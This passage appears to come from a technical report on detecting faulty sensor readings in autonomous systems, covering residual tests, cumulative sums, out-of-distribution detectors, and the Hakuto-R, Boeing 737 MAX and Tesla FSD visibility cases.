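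For one reading, d² is the squared residual divided by its expected variance, V. Suppose the filter predicts a height of 60 m with a standard deviation of 0.75 m, and the barometer's noise has a standard deviation of 1 m. Then V is 0.75² + 1² = 1.56, and a reading of 65 m gives d² = 25/1.56 = 16. Chance alone takes d² above 9 in 0.27% of readings, so a monitor with that limit would reject this one. To keep the same false-alarm rate when testing two readings together, the limit has to rise to 11.8.

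A large d² means that the reading and the prediction differ by more than the filter's uncertainty estimate can explain. The cause could be a bad sensor, a bad model, or a value of M that overstates the prediction's precision. If software always treats the sensor as faulty, it can discard the only correct information it has.

### A correct reading rejected: the Hakuto-R lander

The Japanese company ispace lost its Hakuto-R lunar lander that way on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. SpaceNews reported that the height calculated from the lander's inertial measurement unit had at first converged with the height from its laser rangefinder. When the lander flew over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high, the rangefinder's reading rose sharply because the ground below was much lower.

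The rangefinder's reading was correct, but ispace (2023) reports that it differed from the estimated height by more than the software's designers had expected. The software therefore treated the reading as a sensor fault and blocked the rangefinder's data from then on. The designers had included this filter to keep the lander stable if a sensor failed.

When the lander's estimated height reached zero, it had slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned for touchdown, but its true height was about 5 km. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, and ispace believes it then fell to the surface. The cliff accounts for only about 3 km of the error. ispace doesn't explain the rest, but an inertial estimate accumulates errors when nothing corrects it, so blocking the rangefinder may have made the error grow.

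ispace had changed the landing site after completing the critical design review in February 2021. It concluded that its simulations had not adequately included the terrain along the new route. The height of the ground was thus an environmental variable that the tests had not varied enough, and the error was in the prediction instead of the sensor.

To guard against errors in its own estimate, a filter can let M grow while it rejects readings, so that it accepts larger differences as the estimate becomes less certain. It can also count rejections. One wild reading is probably a sensor fault, but a hundred rejected readings that agree with each other and change smoothly suggest that the estimate may be wrong. Both methods can fail, because a sensor with a constant offset also gives readings that agree with each other, and the filter would eventually accept them. A reading from an independent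 sensor, such as a radar altimeter, would be stronger evidence than any number of repeated readings from the same sensor.

### Adding up small residuals

Another weakness of the chi-square test is that it can miss an error that grows slowly. If a Kalman filter moves its estimate a fraction L of the way towards each new reading, the estimate follows a slow drift, and the residual settles at a/L, where a is the drift per step. For the survey aircraft, with one reading a second and L = 0.1, the residual settles at 2.3 mm/0.1 = 2.3 cm. The noise is at least 1 m, so no reasonable limit on d² would catch the drift.

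The monitor therefore needs a residual that the barometer itself doesn't correct, such as the barometer reading minus the satellite height. It also needs to remember earlier residuals. The cumulative-sum test does this with one line of arithmetic:

S = max(0, S + r − k), with an alarm when S > h

The letters have new meanings here. S is a running total that starts at zero, r is the latest residual, k is an allowance subtracted each time, and h is the alarm limit. With k = 1.5 m, residuals of 1, 4.5, 2 and −3 m give totals of 0, 3, 3.5 and 0 m. Ordinary noise keeps returning the total to zero, but a persistent error makes it grow.

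Suppose the survey aircraft calculates one residual a minute, with noise of 3 m, and the pressure falls by 1 hPa an hour. The mean residual grows by 8.3 m an hour, or about 0.14 m a minute. It reaches a simple limit of three times the noise, or 9 m, after about 65 minutes.

For the cumulative sum, take k = 1.5 m and h = 15 m. The mean residual reaches k after 11 minutes. If t is the time in minutes and noise is ignored, the total from then on is about

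½ × 0.138 × (t − 10.8)²

This passes 15 m after about 26 minutes.

| Test | Alarm, ignoring noise | Height lost by then | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual above 9 m | 65 minutes | 9 m | 12 hours |
| Cumulative sum | 26 minutes | 3.6 m | 16 hours |

The cumulative sum gives the alarm almost two hours before the aircraft would reach the treetops, and it gives fewer false alarms. If the pressure fell by 3 hPa an hour, the alarm would come after about 12 minutes, and the aircraft would reach the trees at 48 minutes.

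The table exaggerates the cumulative sum's advantage, however, because noise can push a single residual over 9 m long before the mean reaches that level. This would happen within about 33 minutes in half of such flights. Noise also makes the cumulative sum raise its alarm earlier, but usually by only a few minutes. An operator who avoids acting on a single noisy value by waiting for the average of several residuals to pass 9 m would wait closer to the full 65 minutes.

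A standard approximation gives the false-alarm interval. With a = k/σ and b = h/σ + 1.166, where σ is the noise, the average number of samples between false alarms is about

(e^(2ab) − 2ab − 1)/(2a²)

Here a is 0.5 and b is 6.17, which gives about 940 samples, or 16 hours, between false alarms. About one three-hour flight in six would have a false alarm. The test also detects only a barometer that reads too high. A second sum on −r would catch readings that are too low, but the interval between false alarms would fall to about 8 hours.

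The allowance k sets how large an error the test ignores. A constant offset of 1 m is below the 1.5 m allowance, so it never builds up, however long the flight lasts. Engineers usually set k to half the smallest error they want to detect quickly, then choose h to give a tolerable false-alarm rate.

This test is sensitive to small, lasting errors because it keeps the sign of each residual. An offset half as large as the noise raises the sum of 25 residuals by 2.5 standard deviations. It raises the sum of their squares, which a chi-square test over the same period would use, by only 0.9 standard deviations.

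### When satellite errors last for minutes

The 16-hour interval assumes that each minute's noise is independent of the last. Errors in satellite-measured height often aren't independent, because the positions of the satellites and the condition of the upper atmosphere change slowly. A receiver that reads 4 m too low now will probably still read too low in a few minutes. In the cumulative sum, this looks the same as a drifting barometer.

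Suppose the correlation between residuals falls by a factor of e every 10 minutes. Successive residuals then have a correlation ρ of 0.90. Over a long period, the variance of their sum is larger than for independent noise by a factor of

(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) ≈ 20

The standard deviation of the sum is therefore about 4.5 times larger, and false alarms come roughly once an hour instead of once every 16 hours. Sampling every second wouldn't help, since it would mostly record the same error again.

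One remedy is to subtract the predictable part by using rₜ − ρrₜ₋₁ instead of rₜ. This reduces the noise from 3 m to 1.3 m and makes it independent again, but it also reduces a constant offset of 8.3 m to 0.8 m. The false alarm rate becomes predictable, but the test takes much longer to detect the offset. Readings with correlated noise contain less information about an offset, and no choice of k and h can restore it.

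Engineers should therefore measure the false-alarm interval on recorded flights in which they know the barometer was right. At one false alarm every 16 hours, they need about 160 hours of data to observe even ten.

### Why one sensor can't separate an offset from a disturbance

Better statistics cannot always make up for a missing sensor. Suppose the aircraft's height changes in response to a command u and an unknown disturbance w, such as rising air, and the barometer has an offset b. Leaving out random noise,

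xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ

yₜ = xₜ + bₜ

Now imagine a second aircraft with a perfect barometer. Let its height be x′ₜ = xₜ + bₜ and its disturbance

w′ₜ = wₜ + bₜ₊₁ − bₜ

Substituting these into the equations gives x′ₜ₊₁ = x′ₜ + uₜ + w′ₜ, so the second aircraft obeys the same law of motion. It also produces the same readings in response to the same commands, even though its height differs from the first aircraft's by b.

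In the example, the controller commands a descent of 8.3 m over an hour while the reading stays at 60 m. Either the pressure fell and the aircraft sank by 8.3 m, or air rising at 2.3 mm a second cancelled the descent and the aircraft is still at 60 m. Any monitor that receives only the commands and readings gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. This applies to Kalman filters, cumulative sums and out-of-distribution detectors.

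The argument assumes that any disturbance is possible. If the reading jumps by 8.3 m in a second, the disturbance would need an upward speed of 8.3 m/s. An engineer may be able to rule that out, which is why rate limits work for sudden errors. For a slow drift, the required disturbance is too small to rule out. The engineer can then judge whether a sensor error or a real disturbance is more probable, but can't prove it from the readings.

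A second sensor removes the ambiguity if its errors have a different cause. The barometer alone gives only x + b, the sum of the height and the offset. Subtracting the height from satellite positioning leaves b, apart from the satellite's own error. Engineers can add b to the Kalman filter's state so that the filter uses both sensors to estimate height and offset together.

### Probing with a known signal

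Without a second sensor, an engineer can drive the system with a randomly chosen pattern of commands and check whether the reading responds as it should. A disturbance such as a gust could in principle produce the same response, but it is unlikely to match a random pattern.

For example, the survey aircraft could alternately climb 2 m above and descend 2 m below its usual height. If the barometer's scale is right, its reading should change by the same amounts. With n independent readings and random noise of σ metres, the standard error of the estimated scale is about σ/(2√n). For σ = 1 m and 100 readings, the standard error is 0.05, small enough to detect a scale of 1.2. If gusts raise the noise to 5 m, the same precision requires 2,500 readings.

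The feedback loop can hide the result, depending on where the engineer adds the signal. If the set value rises by 2 m, the controller climbs until the reading has risen by 2 m, whatever the scale. At a scale of 1.2, the aircraft climbs only 1.67 m. The error is visible in the total climb the controller commanded, but not in the final reading.

Probing in height reveals a frozen value even more easily, because the reading doesn't move at all. It also reveals a long delay, but not a constant offset, because an offset doesn't change the measured size of a climb. To find an offset, the action has to create a situation where the correct reading is known. The aircraft could land back at its take-off point, where the height should read zero. In a factory, a valve could briefly connect a pressure sensor to a reference pressure.

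Every probe has drawbacks. A 2 m descent uses a tenth of the survey aircraft's 20 m margin, or a larger share if barometer drift has already reduced that margin. The extra movement also consumes energy, wears the actuators and may spoil the survey images. A smaller probe signal reduces these drawbacks but takes longer to detect. Landing to check the offset interrupts the mission.

### Behaviour checks on the Boeing 737 MAX

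A system can use some of the manoeuvres it already makes as probes. Boeing uses this idea in a new monitoring system for the 737 MAX. The aircraft has only two angle-of-attack vanes, one on each side of the nose, so a majority vote cannot identify a faulty one. False data from a single malfunctioning vane contributed to each of the fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) explains that five software monitors check whether each vane behaves as it should, and describes three of them:

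- During take-off, when the nose rises, the vane should briefly turn to a high value.
- Once the aircraft has gained enough speed, the vane should read close to zero.
- After a bird strike, a vane may turn to a very high value and lose the electric current that keeps it free of ice.

If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data from reaching other systems or substitutes a default value. The pilots see an alert showing whether the left or right vane failed. Boeing has also added a switch that turns off the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, in case a false reading gets past the monitors.

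These checks can detect a fault even when the two vanes agree. If water had frozen both vanes before take-off, neither would turn when the nose rose, and the software could reject both. But the vanes on flight 888T froze in cruise, too late for the take-off checks to help. Whether the 737's system would catch that failure depends on the two monitors that Boeing doesn't describe.

Boeing tested the system in simulators and in flight, where engineers inserted simulated failures. They also searched several million flight records from the 737 MAX and the previous generation for vane failures. According to a Boeing engineer, "every single one of those events would have been caught" by the new monitors. This is encouraging, but Boeing does not report how many failures it found or how often the monitors would have rejected a good vane. If there were 30 failures and the monitors caught them all,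 the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. The test is also weaker evidence if the engineers already knew about those failures when they designed the monitors.

The US regulator certified the 737 MAX 10, the first model with the enhanced system, on 20 October 2026, according to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) states that, from that certification, US law gives Boeing one year to start fitting the system or an equivalent to every newly built MAX, and gives operators three years to update existing aircraft. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* lists the deadlines as October 2027 and October 2029.

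Approval of the Boeing 737 Max 10 outside the United States was still incomplete in early December 2026. *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026) reports that Canadian and European regulators were in the final stages of their reviews. Transport Canada, which had been running its own test flights, expected to finish in early 2027 if the aircraft met all Canadian requirements.

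## Detecting inputs outside the training data

The monitors described so far need a second sensor or a physical model, and an engineer has to choose which readings to compare. An out-of-distribution detector instead compares each input with the training data, and its score rises as the input becomes less similar to that data. It can react to combinations of readings that the engineer didn't anticipate, but an unusual input may still be correct.

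### Choosing what to compare

To build a detector, engineers choose a representation of the input, a way to score it and a threshold for the alarm. The representation is the list of numbers that the detector compares. For the survey aircraft, it could be the heights from the barometer and the satellite receiver. Camera images are harder to compare because a slight movement of the camera changes most of the pixels, so engineers usually pass the image through a neural network and compare the numbers from one of its inner layers.

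A network trained for a task may discard information that the detector needs. Suppose a controller learned to combine the barometer and satellite heights while the pressure was nearly constant, with random noise of 1 m in the barometer and 2.8 m in the satellite receiver. The best combination gives the barometer a weight of about 8/9. If the barometer reads 60 m and the satellite receiver 35 m, the combined height is 57 m. A detector that receives only the combined height finds nothing unusual, although the two sensors differ by 25 m.

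### Four scores

Suppose the training logs include take-offs and landings, and each sensor's readings have a mean of 50 m and a standard deviation of 15 m. If the difference between the two sensors' readings has a standard deviation of 3 m, as in the cumulative-sum example, their correlation is 0.98.

The first score is the *distance to the training mean, scaled by covariance*, also known as the Mahalanobis distance. Its square is

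D² = (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)

where z is the input, μ the mean of the training inputs and Σ their covariance. The formula resembles the Kalman filter's d², but it measures distance from the training data instead of from a prediction.

A barometer height of 60 m is 0.7 standard deviations from its mean, and a satellite height of 35 m is 1 standard deviation from its own. Both are ordinary, so checking each sensor separately would accept them. D² is 1.4 if Σ leaves out the correlation between the two heights, but 69 if Σ includes it. Only 0.27% of normally distributed pairs have a D² above 11.8.

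A single mean and covariance describe one cluster of data. If half the training flights had been at 50 m and half at 70 m, the mean would be 60 m, and an input of 60 m would get the lowest possible score even though the controller had never trained at that altitude.

*Nearest-neighbour distance* avoids this problem by measuring the distance to stored training inputs:

s(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training input. Setting k above 1 prevents one odd record from making nearby inputs look familiar. In the example, the training pairs lie close to the line where both heights are equal, and the pair (60, 35) is 18 m from that line. This score depends on the units, so engineers have to rescale the inputs before combining metres with degrees.

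To calculate the *reconstruction error*, engineers train one network to compress the input and another to restore it:

s(z) = ‖z − dec(enc(z))‖²

A model that compresses and then reconstructs its input should distort inputs unlike the training data. The simplest such model for the aircraft compresses the two heights to their average and returns that average for both. It turns heights of 60 m and 35 m into 47.5 m each, a total squared error of about 313 m².

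*Ensemble disagreement* uses M networks trained for the same task from different random starting points:

s(z) = (1/M) Σ ‖gₘ(z) − ḡ(z)‖²

where gₘ(z) is the output of network m and ḡ(z) is the average output. The networks agree on the training data because training forced them to, and they may differ elsewhere. They may also share a mistake. If all of them learned the weight of 8/9, they all estimate a height of 57 m from the pair (60, 35), and their disagreement is zero.

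The table compares the scores for four pairs of heights. Limits of 3 standard deviations, 11.8, and 40 m² would each reject fewer than 1% of ordinary pairs.

| Barometer | Satellite | Largest deviation of one sensor | D² | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 57 m | 0.7 standard deviations | 1.3 | 4.5 m² |
| 60 m | 52 m | 0.7 standard deviations | 7.3 | 32 m² |
| 60 m | 35 m | 1.0 standard deviations | 69 | 313 m² |
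| 150 m | 150 m | 6.7 standard deviations | 45 | 0 m² |

Reconstruction fails to detect the flight at 150 m because this simple network reconstructs any pair of equal heights perfectly. More complex networks can also reconstruct inputs they never trained on, so engineers have to test for this failure.

None of the scores flags the second pair, although the aircraft has lost about 8 m of its 20 m margin. D² reaches 11.8 when the sensors differ by about 10 m, which takes about 75 minutes if pressure falls at 1 hPa an hour. The cumulative sum took 26 minutes with the same two sensors because it adds up earlier residuals. Engineers who already know which comparison matters should therefore make it directly. The detector is more useful for combinations they didn't anticipate.

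### Setting the threshold on held-out data

The limit of 11.8 assumes normally distributed data, which is rarely true of the numbers inside a neural network. Conformal prediction sets a threshold without that assumption. Engineers score n ordinary inputs that they kept out of training and sort the scores from lowest to highest. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, give the rule as

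k = ⌈(n + 1)α⌉, τ = S₍ₖ₎

where α is the share of ordinary inputs the detector should accept, the brackets mean rounding up, and the threshold τ is the k-th lowest score. With 999 held-out inputs and α = 0.99, the threshold is the 990th score.

The rule works because a new ordinary input is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. The chance that it ranks k-th or lower is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least α. If k is n + 1, the threshold is infinite and the detector never raises an alarm. To accept 99.9% of inputs with a finite threshold, engineers need at least 999 held-out inputs.

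The guarantee requires the held-out and new inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Successive video frames break this assumption. A minute of video at 20 frames a second contains 1,200 frames, but they all show nearly the same place in the same light. Engineers get a more reliable threshold by holding out whole flights or drives and taking only a few frames from each. A new season, or a controller that visits different places, also breaks the assumption. Yu and colleagues warn that the guarantee doesn't automatically carry over when the policy changes.

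Even when the assumption holds, the guaranteed false-alarm rate is an average over all conditions. If a tenth of the inputs are recorded at dusk and every false alarm happens then, an overall rate of 1% means a rate of 10% at dusk. The true rate for a particular detector also depends on which inputs were held out. With 999 held-out inputs, it will usually be within about 0.3 percentage points of 1%.

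The conformal guarantee does not cover how many bad inputs the detector catches. A detector that assigned random scores would satisfy it and catch 1% of the bad inputs. A supplier who quotes the guarantee still has to show results on inputs that should cause an alarm.

### Seventy-two false alarms an hour

A camera that delivers 20 frames a second produces 72,000 an hour. If 0.1% of ordinary frames exceed the threshold, the detector gives 72 false alarms an hour. If the camera degrades once in 100 hours, there are 7,200 false alarms for each real event.

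Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more of the bad frames. A limit of one false alarm in ten hours allows only one ordinary frame in 720,000 to exceed the threshold, and the conformal rule then requires 719,999 independent held-out inputs.

The usual alternative is to require several high scores within a short time. The table shows the effect of two such rules, assuming frames exceed the threshold independently. The last two columns give the average delay when a degraded camera pushes every frame, or only 30% of frames, over the threshold.

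| Rule for an alarm | False alarms | Delay, every frame high | Delay, 30% of frames high |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high frame | 72 an hour | 0.05 s | 0.17 s |
| Three high frames in a row | One in 14,000 hours | 0.15 s | 2.6 s |
| Three of the last 20 frames | One in 80 hours | 0.15 s | 0.5 s |

Requiring three high-scoring frames in a row appears to work best when the scores are steady. When they fluctuate, a single low-scoring frame restarts the count, so the rule that uses the last 20 frames works better.

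Real frames aren't independent, so the false-alarm figures are far too good. Suppose each false alarm comes from a strange but harmless scene that lasts two seconds, or 40 frames. The 72 high frames an hour then come from about two scenes, and both rules give an alarm for nearly every one. To ignore these scenes, the detector would have to wait longer than two seconds. A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) covers 90 m during a three-second wait. The survey aircraft, with pressure falling by 1 hPa an hour, loses only 14 cm of altitude during a one-minute wait. Long windows therefore suit slow drift, while a car's detector needs a score that separates good frames from bad ones within a second or so.

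### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous inputs

The first snowfall of winter changes every image from the survey aircraft's camera, so a detector trained on summer flights gives high scores for hours, even if the aircraft holds its height by barometer and satellite and the snow does no harm.

The opposite case, in which a dangerous situation produces familiar readings, is worse. If the aircraft has only a barometer, it keeps reading 60 m as it descends towards the trees, so the score stays low until the crash, whichever score and threshold the engineers chose.

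Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review these detectors from the point of view of safety engineers. They separate the conditions a system is meant to handle, called its operational design domain, from the part of that domain which its model covers. Their example is a car that recognises traffic signs and can fail on one in three ways:

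- A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe.
- A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data contain too few examples.
- The training data contain the sign, but the model didn't learn it.

Measuring an input's distance from the training data can reveal the first two gaps but is poorly suited to the third, because the sign is close to images in the training set. Ensemble disagreement may help with the third if the networks differ in how they failed to learn the sign. A reviewer should therefore ask which of these gaps a detector is supposed to find, since testing it on foreign signs gives little evidence of whether it can detect signs the model failed to learn.

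Hodge and colleagues list blurred camera images, worn sensor mountings and a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit among the causes of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for a given input stays the same. The term fits a slightly blurred image, which still shows the same sign, but not the mix-up of units, because a reading of 50 means a mild day in Fahrenheit and deadly heat in Celsius.

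The review treats detection as part of a system's whole life. The developers' safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough, has to include evidence that it will stay safe enough in use. Developers also need an update strategy that specifies what happens after an alarm, because a detector can correctly identify an unfamiliar input without determining how the controller should respond.

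### Models that hide unfamiliar actions

Some controllers plan by using a learned model to predict the result of each possible action. A detector can then score each predicted result and reject actions whose results look unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues found that this check can fail because of the model, even if the score and threshold are reasonable.

Researchers trained a model on images of a simulated vehicle steering around an obstacle. The training data contained no collisions, so the many examples near the obstacle included only steering commands that avoided it. Because those commands varied little, the model learned that steering had hardly any effect there. When the researchers gave it an unsafe command, it predicted nearly the same result as for a safe one. The prediction resembled the training data, so the detector accepted the command. Much as with a hidden coupling, the model did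 not learn the effect of a quantity that barely varied in training.

A short calculation gives the size of the problem. Let d be the difference between a new command and a familiar one. The true result changes by at least md, but the predicted result changes by at most Ld, where L is less than m. If the model's error for the familiar command is ε₀, its error for the new one is at least

(m − L)d − ε₀

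The detector's score rises by at most KLd, where K is the score's sensitivity to the prediction. If the familiar command's score was γ below the threshold, the detector is certain to accept every command within a distance of γ/(KL) from the familiar one, provided the bounds on m and L still hold at that distance.

For example, suppose m = 1, K = 1, γ = 0.05 and ε₀ = 0.01. If the model is unresponsive, with L = 0.1, the detector accepts commands up to d = 0.5, where the prediction error is at least 0.44. If L = 0.9, the detector is guaranteed to accept commands only up to d = 0.056, where the formula gives no positive lower bound on the error.

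Their remedy, sensitivity shaping, adds a penalty during training whenever the model responds too weakly to a change of command:

penalty = max(0, g − ‖∂F/∂u‖²)

The penalty pushes the squared sensitivity of the predicted next state F to the command u toward a target g. Yu and colleagues apply it only where training data are plentiful, because a steep response elsewhere could magnify errors. The penalty makes the model respond more to commands, but not necessarily correctly.

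They tested it on the simulated vehicle, a real robot avoiding obstacles at 0.5 m/s, and a robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Flow matching, one of the scores in the table, uses a network that maps the training data to a bell-shaped distribution. Inputs that land far from the centre of that distribution get high scores.

| Task and measure | Score | Ordinary training | Sensitivity shaping |
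|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle, successes | Nearest neighbour | 60% | 80% |
| Simulated vehicle, successes | Flow matching | 91% | 96% |
| Simulated vehicle, successes | Ensemble | 38% | 44% |
| Real robot, successes | Nearest neighbour | 24% | 38% |
| Real robot, successes | Flow matching | 90% | 100% |
| Real robot, successes | Ensemble | 15% | 75% |
| Block, failures with a fixed policy | Ensemble | 19.6% | 15.0% |
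| Block, failures with a policy trained in the model | Ensemble | 11.8% | 4.7% |

The vehicle and the real robot received random commands, and the detector was meant to replace the dangerous ones. Without a detector, the fixed policy for the block task failed in 24.3% of attempts.

The most convincing results are those for the block, which come from 1,000 trials each, and the nearest-neighbour result for the simulated vehicle, which comes from 200. The real robot had only 50 trials. If both flow-matching detectors were equally good, a difference as large as 45 against 50 successes would occur about once in 18 such comparisons. The ensemble's large gain, from 15% to 75%, may come from a different number of runs, since neither percentage is a whole number of trials out of 50.

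For the policy trained in the model, reducing failures also raised the share of safe but unfinished attempts from 1.3% to 5.3%. Lowering α from 0.90 to 0.80 made the detector reject more commands. Failures stayed almost the same, at 4.6%, but unfinished attempts rose to 15.7%. At α = 0.95, 8.5% of attempts failed and 0.7% didn't finish, which was the lowest combined total. An operator has to decide how much worse a dropped block is than an unfinished job before choosing the threshold.

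Yu and colleagues study unfamiliar actions, not wrong sensor readings. On the real robot, changes in the scene also made the ensemble's members disagree, and the filter rejected more than half of the commands. The researchers leave such changes in the observations to future work.

### Degraded cameras: the EA26002 investigation

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. It relies entirely on cameras to perceive the road. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, and added a system to detect when the cameras' view has degraded. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether that system detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time.

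NHTSA opened investigation EA26002 on 18 March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). It covers an estimated 3,203,754 Tesla Model S, X, 3, Y and Cybertruck vehicles with FSD. It followed a preliminary evaluation that began in October 2024 with four reported crashes and about 2.4 million vehicles.

By the time of the upgrade, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

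These crashes can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because NHTSA selected cases that had gone wrong and doesn't report how often the system gave a timely warning. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for such crashes, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA quotes this figure and gives no estimate of its own. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reported that analysis had "determined" that the update would have affected only three, a stronger claim than the document supports. Even in those three, the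 update might only have given an earlier warning without preventing the crash. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated system, and in March the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

Little of Tesla's case is public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) argues that disclosing the company's marked answers would cause it substantial competitive harm. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response has no public version. In a second document, which closed the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA notes that Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability in April 2025 and said it eliminates the degradation from glare. Jalopnik reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company removed radar because cameras had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise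 ratio. That may be true in clear weather, but the survey aircraft's rangefinder was also the noisier sensor until the pressure changed, and fog can affect every camera on a car at once.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, contains 24 questions, many of them useful for judging any such detector. NHTSA asks for the alarm thresholds, the numbers of correct, false and missed detections, and the time the system takes to recognize an obscured view after it first appears and then to issue the alert. It asks what Tesla did to reduce false braking and whether this led to more missed detections. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which matters because even a perfect detector is of little use if the driver doesn't notice the alert.

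The questions about training examples of fog, glare and dust suggest that Tesla's detector is a classifier trained to recognise bad visibility. A detector that scores how unfamiliar an input is might not have done better. NHTSA describes these conditions as relatively common, so they may be well represented in the driving software's training data. An image could then score as familiar even when glare hides the car ahead.

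The detector must also alert the driver early enough to stop. At 30 m/s, a driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 124 m to stop. If fog limits the view to 80 m, an alert that comes when a stationary car appears is too late. The detector has to respond to the fog itself, before any obstacle is visible.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the details of each crash and the answer about reducing false detections (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Electrek (2026) explains that an engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or presses for a recall. Digital Trends still described the investigation as under way in October (*Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*), and no recall or closure had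 been reported by early December 2026.

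## Training and fallback measures that limit the harm of a wrong reading

An alarm makes the aircraft safer only if it triggers a response. Engineers can prepare the controller for wrong readings before flight, or plan a response for when a reading becomes doubtful. They can also combine the measures in the table.

| Measure | Main advantage | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Train for tolerance | Works without an alarm | A good guess at the errors to come |
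| Drop or down-weight the sensor | A false alarm costs little | Another source of the same information |
| Hand over to a fallback controller | Works without a diagnosis of the fault | Time and room to recover |
| Adapt while running | Can restore normal performance | Reliable evidence of what has changed |

### Randomising sensor errors in training

In a simulator, engineers know the true height. They can add a random error to the barometer reading at the start of each simulated flight and score the controller on the true height, so that the controller learns how much to rely on the barometer.

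Suppose the survey aircraft combines its barometer, with random noise of 1 m, and its laser rangefinder, with 2 m. If the simulated pressure errors have a standard deviation of s metres, the weight on the barometer that gives the smallest mean squared error is

w = 4/(5 + s²)

| s in training | Weight on the barometer | Random error at constant pressure | Height lost if pressure falls by 3 hPa |
|---|---|---|---|
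| 0 | 0.80 | 0.9 m | 20 m |
| 3 m | 0.29 | 1.5 m | 7 m |
| 8.3 m | 0.05 | 1.9 m | 1.4 m |

The protection costs some precision on every ordinary flight, as the third column shows.

The simulated error also has to last as long as a real one. Suppose the controller averages 100 readings from each sensor at a steady height. If the simulator draws a new barometer error with s = 3 m for every reading, averaging reduces it along with the other noise, and the best weight on the barometer stays at 0.29. If the error stays constant throughout each flight, averaging can't reduce it, and the best weight falls to 0.004. A controller trained with a new error at every step would therefore give the barometer too much weight when the real error drifts slowly.

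Training of this kind covers only the errors that engineers anticipated, as Lemmel and colleagues point out. It can still cover a hidden coupling, because engineers can anticipate an error without knowing its cause. A controller trained with offsets of up to 25 m is prepared for any coupling that produces such an offset, whether through the weather or a gust during zeroing. If the aircraft has only a barometer, however, randomisation can't teach the controller the true height, so at best the controller learns to fly higher.

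Extreme sensor noise often makes reinforcement learning unstable, according to *RoboDreamer* (2026), which concerns walking robots. The paper's remedy is to train a teacher policy first, then train a student to copy the teacher's actions while the student's most recent observations are hidden.

### Hiding inputs at random

Engineers can also hide some inputs during training so that the controller learns to manage without them. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) applies this to a fusion machine with 114 sensor channels that may be unavailable. At the start of each simulated run, every channel has a 0.3 probability of being replaced by its average value. The resulting policy performed nearly as well as one trained for the exact set of sensors in use. Each channel is hidden independently, with an average of 34 hidden per run, so training rarely simulates a single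 fault that disables a whole group of neighbouring sensors.

On the real machine, the list of hidden channels comes from an inspection before each plasma pulse, so the bad sensors are already known. A wrong reading that looks normal stays in the input. Suppose the survey aircraft's controller has learned to use only the rangefinder when the barometer is missing, and to give the barometer a weight of 0.8 when it is present. If the pressure falls by 1 hPa, the barometer is still present, so the aircraft still flies 6.6 m too low.

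Hiding inputs during training can also help with corrupted readings, by making a policy rely less on any one input. *La-JEPA* (2026) compared two robot policies on a simulated test with noisy images. The policy trained with only its wrist camera sometimes hidden succeeded in 42.0% of attempts, and the one trained with either camera sometimes hidden succeeded in 67.1%. With altered camera viewpoints, the rates were 11.4% and 43.8%.

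The effect of random hiding on normal performance varies. In six simulated tasks, *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) found that it slowed early learning but gave equal or slightly better final scores. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, found a large drop in normal performance on a real two-armed robot. They tested it on six tasks, such as folding a towel, with five attempts at each. In the vision-loss test, all camera input had a 10% chance of disappearing each time the policy planned its next few actions.

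| Training | Successes with all inputs | Successes with vision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Random hiding | 4 of 30 | Not tested |
| Targeted hiding | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

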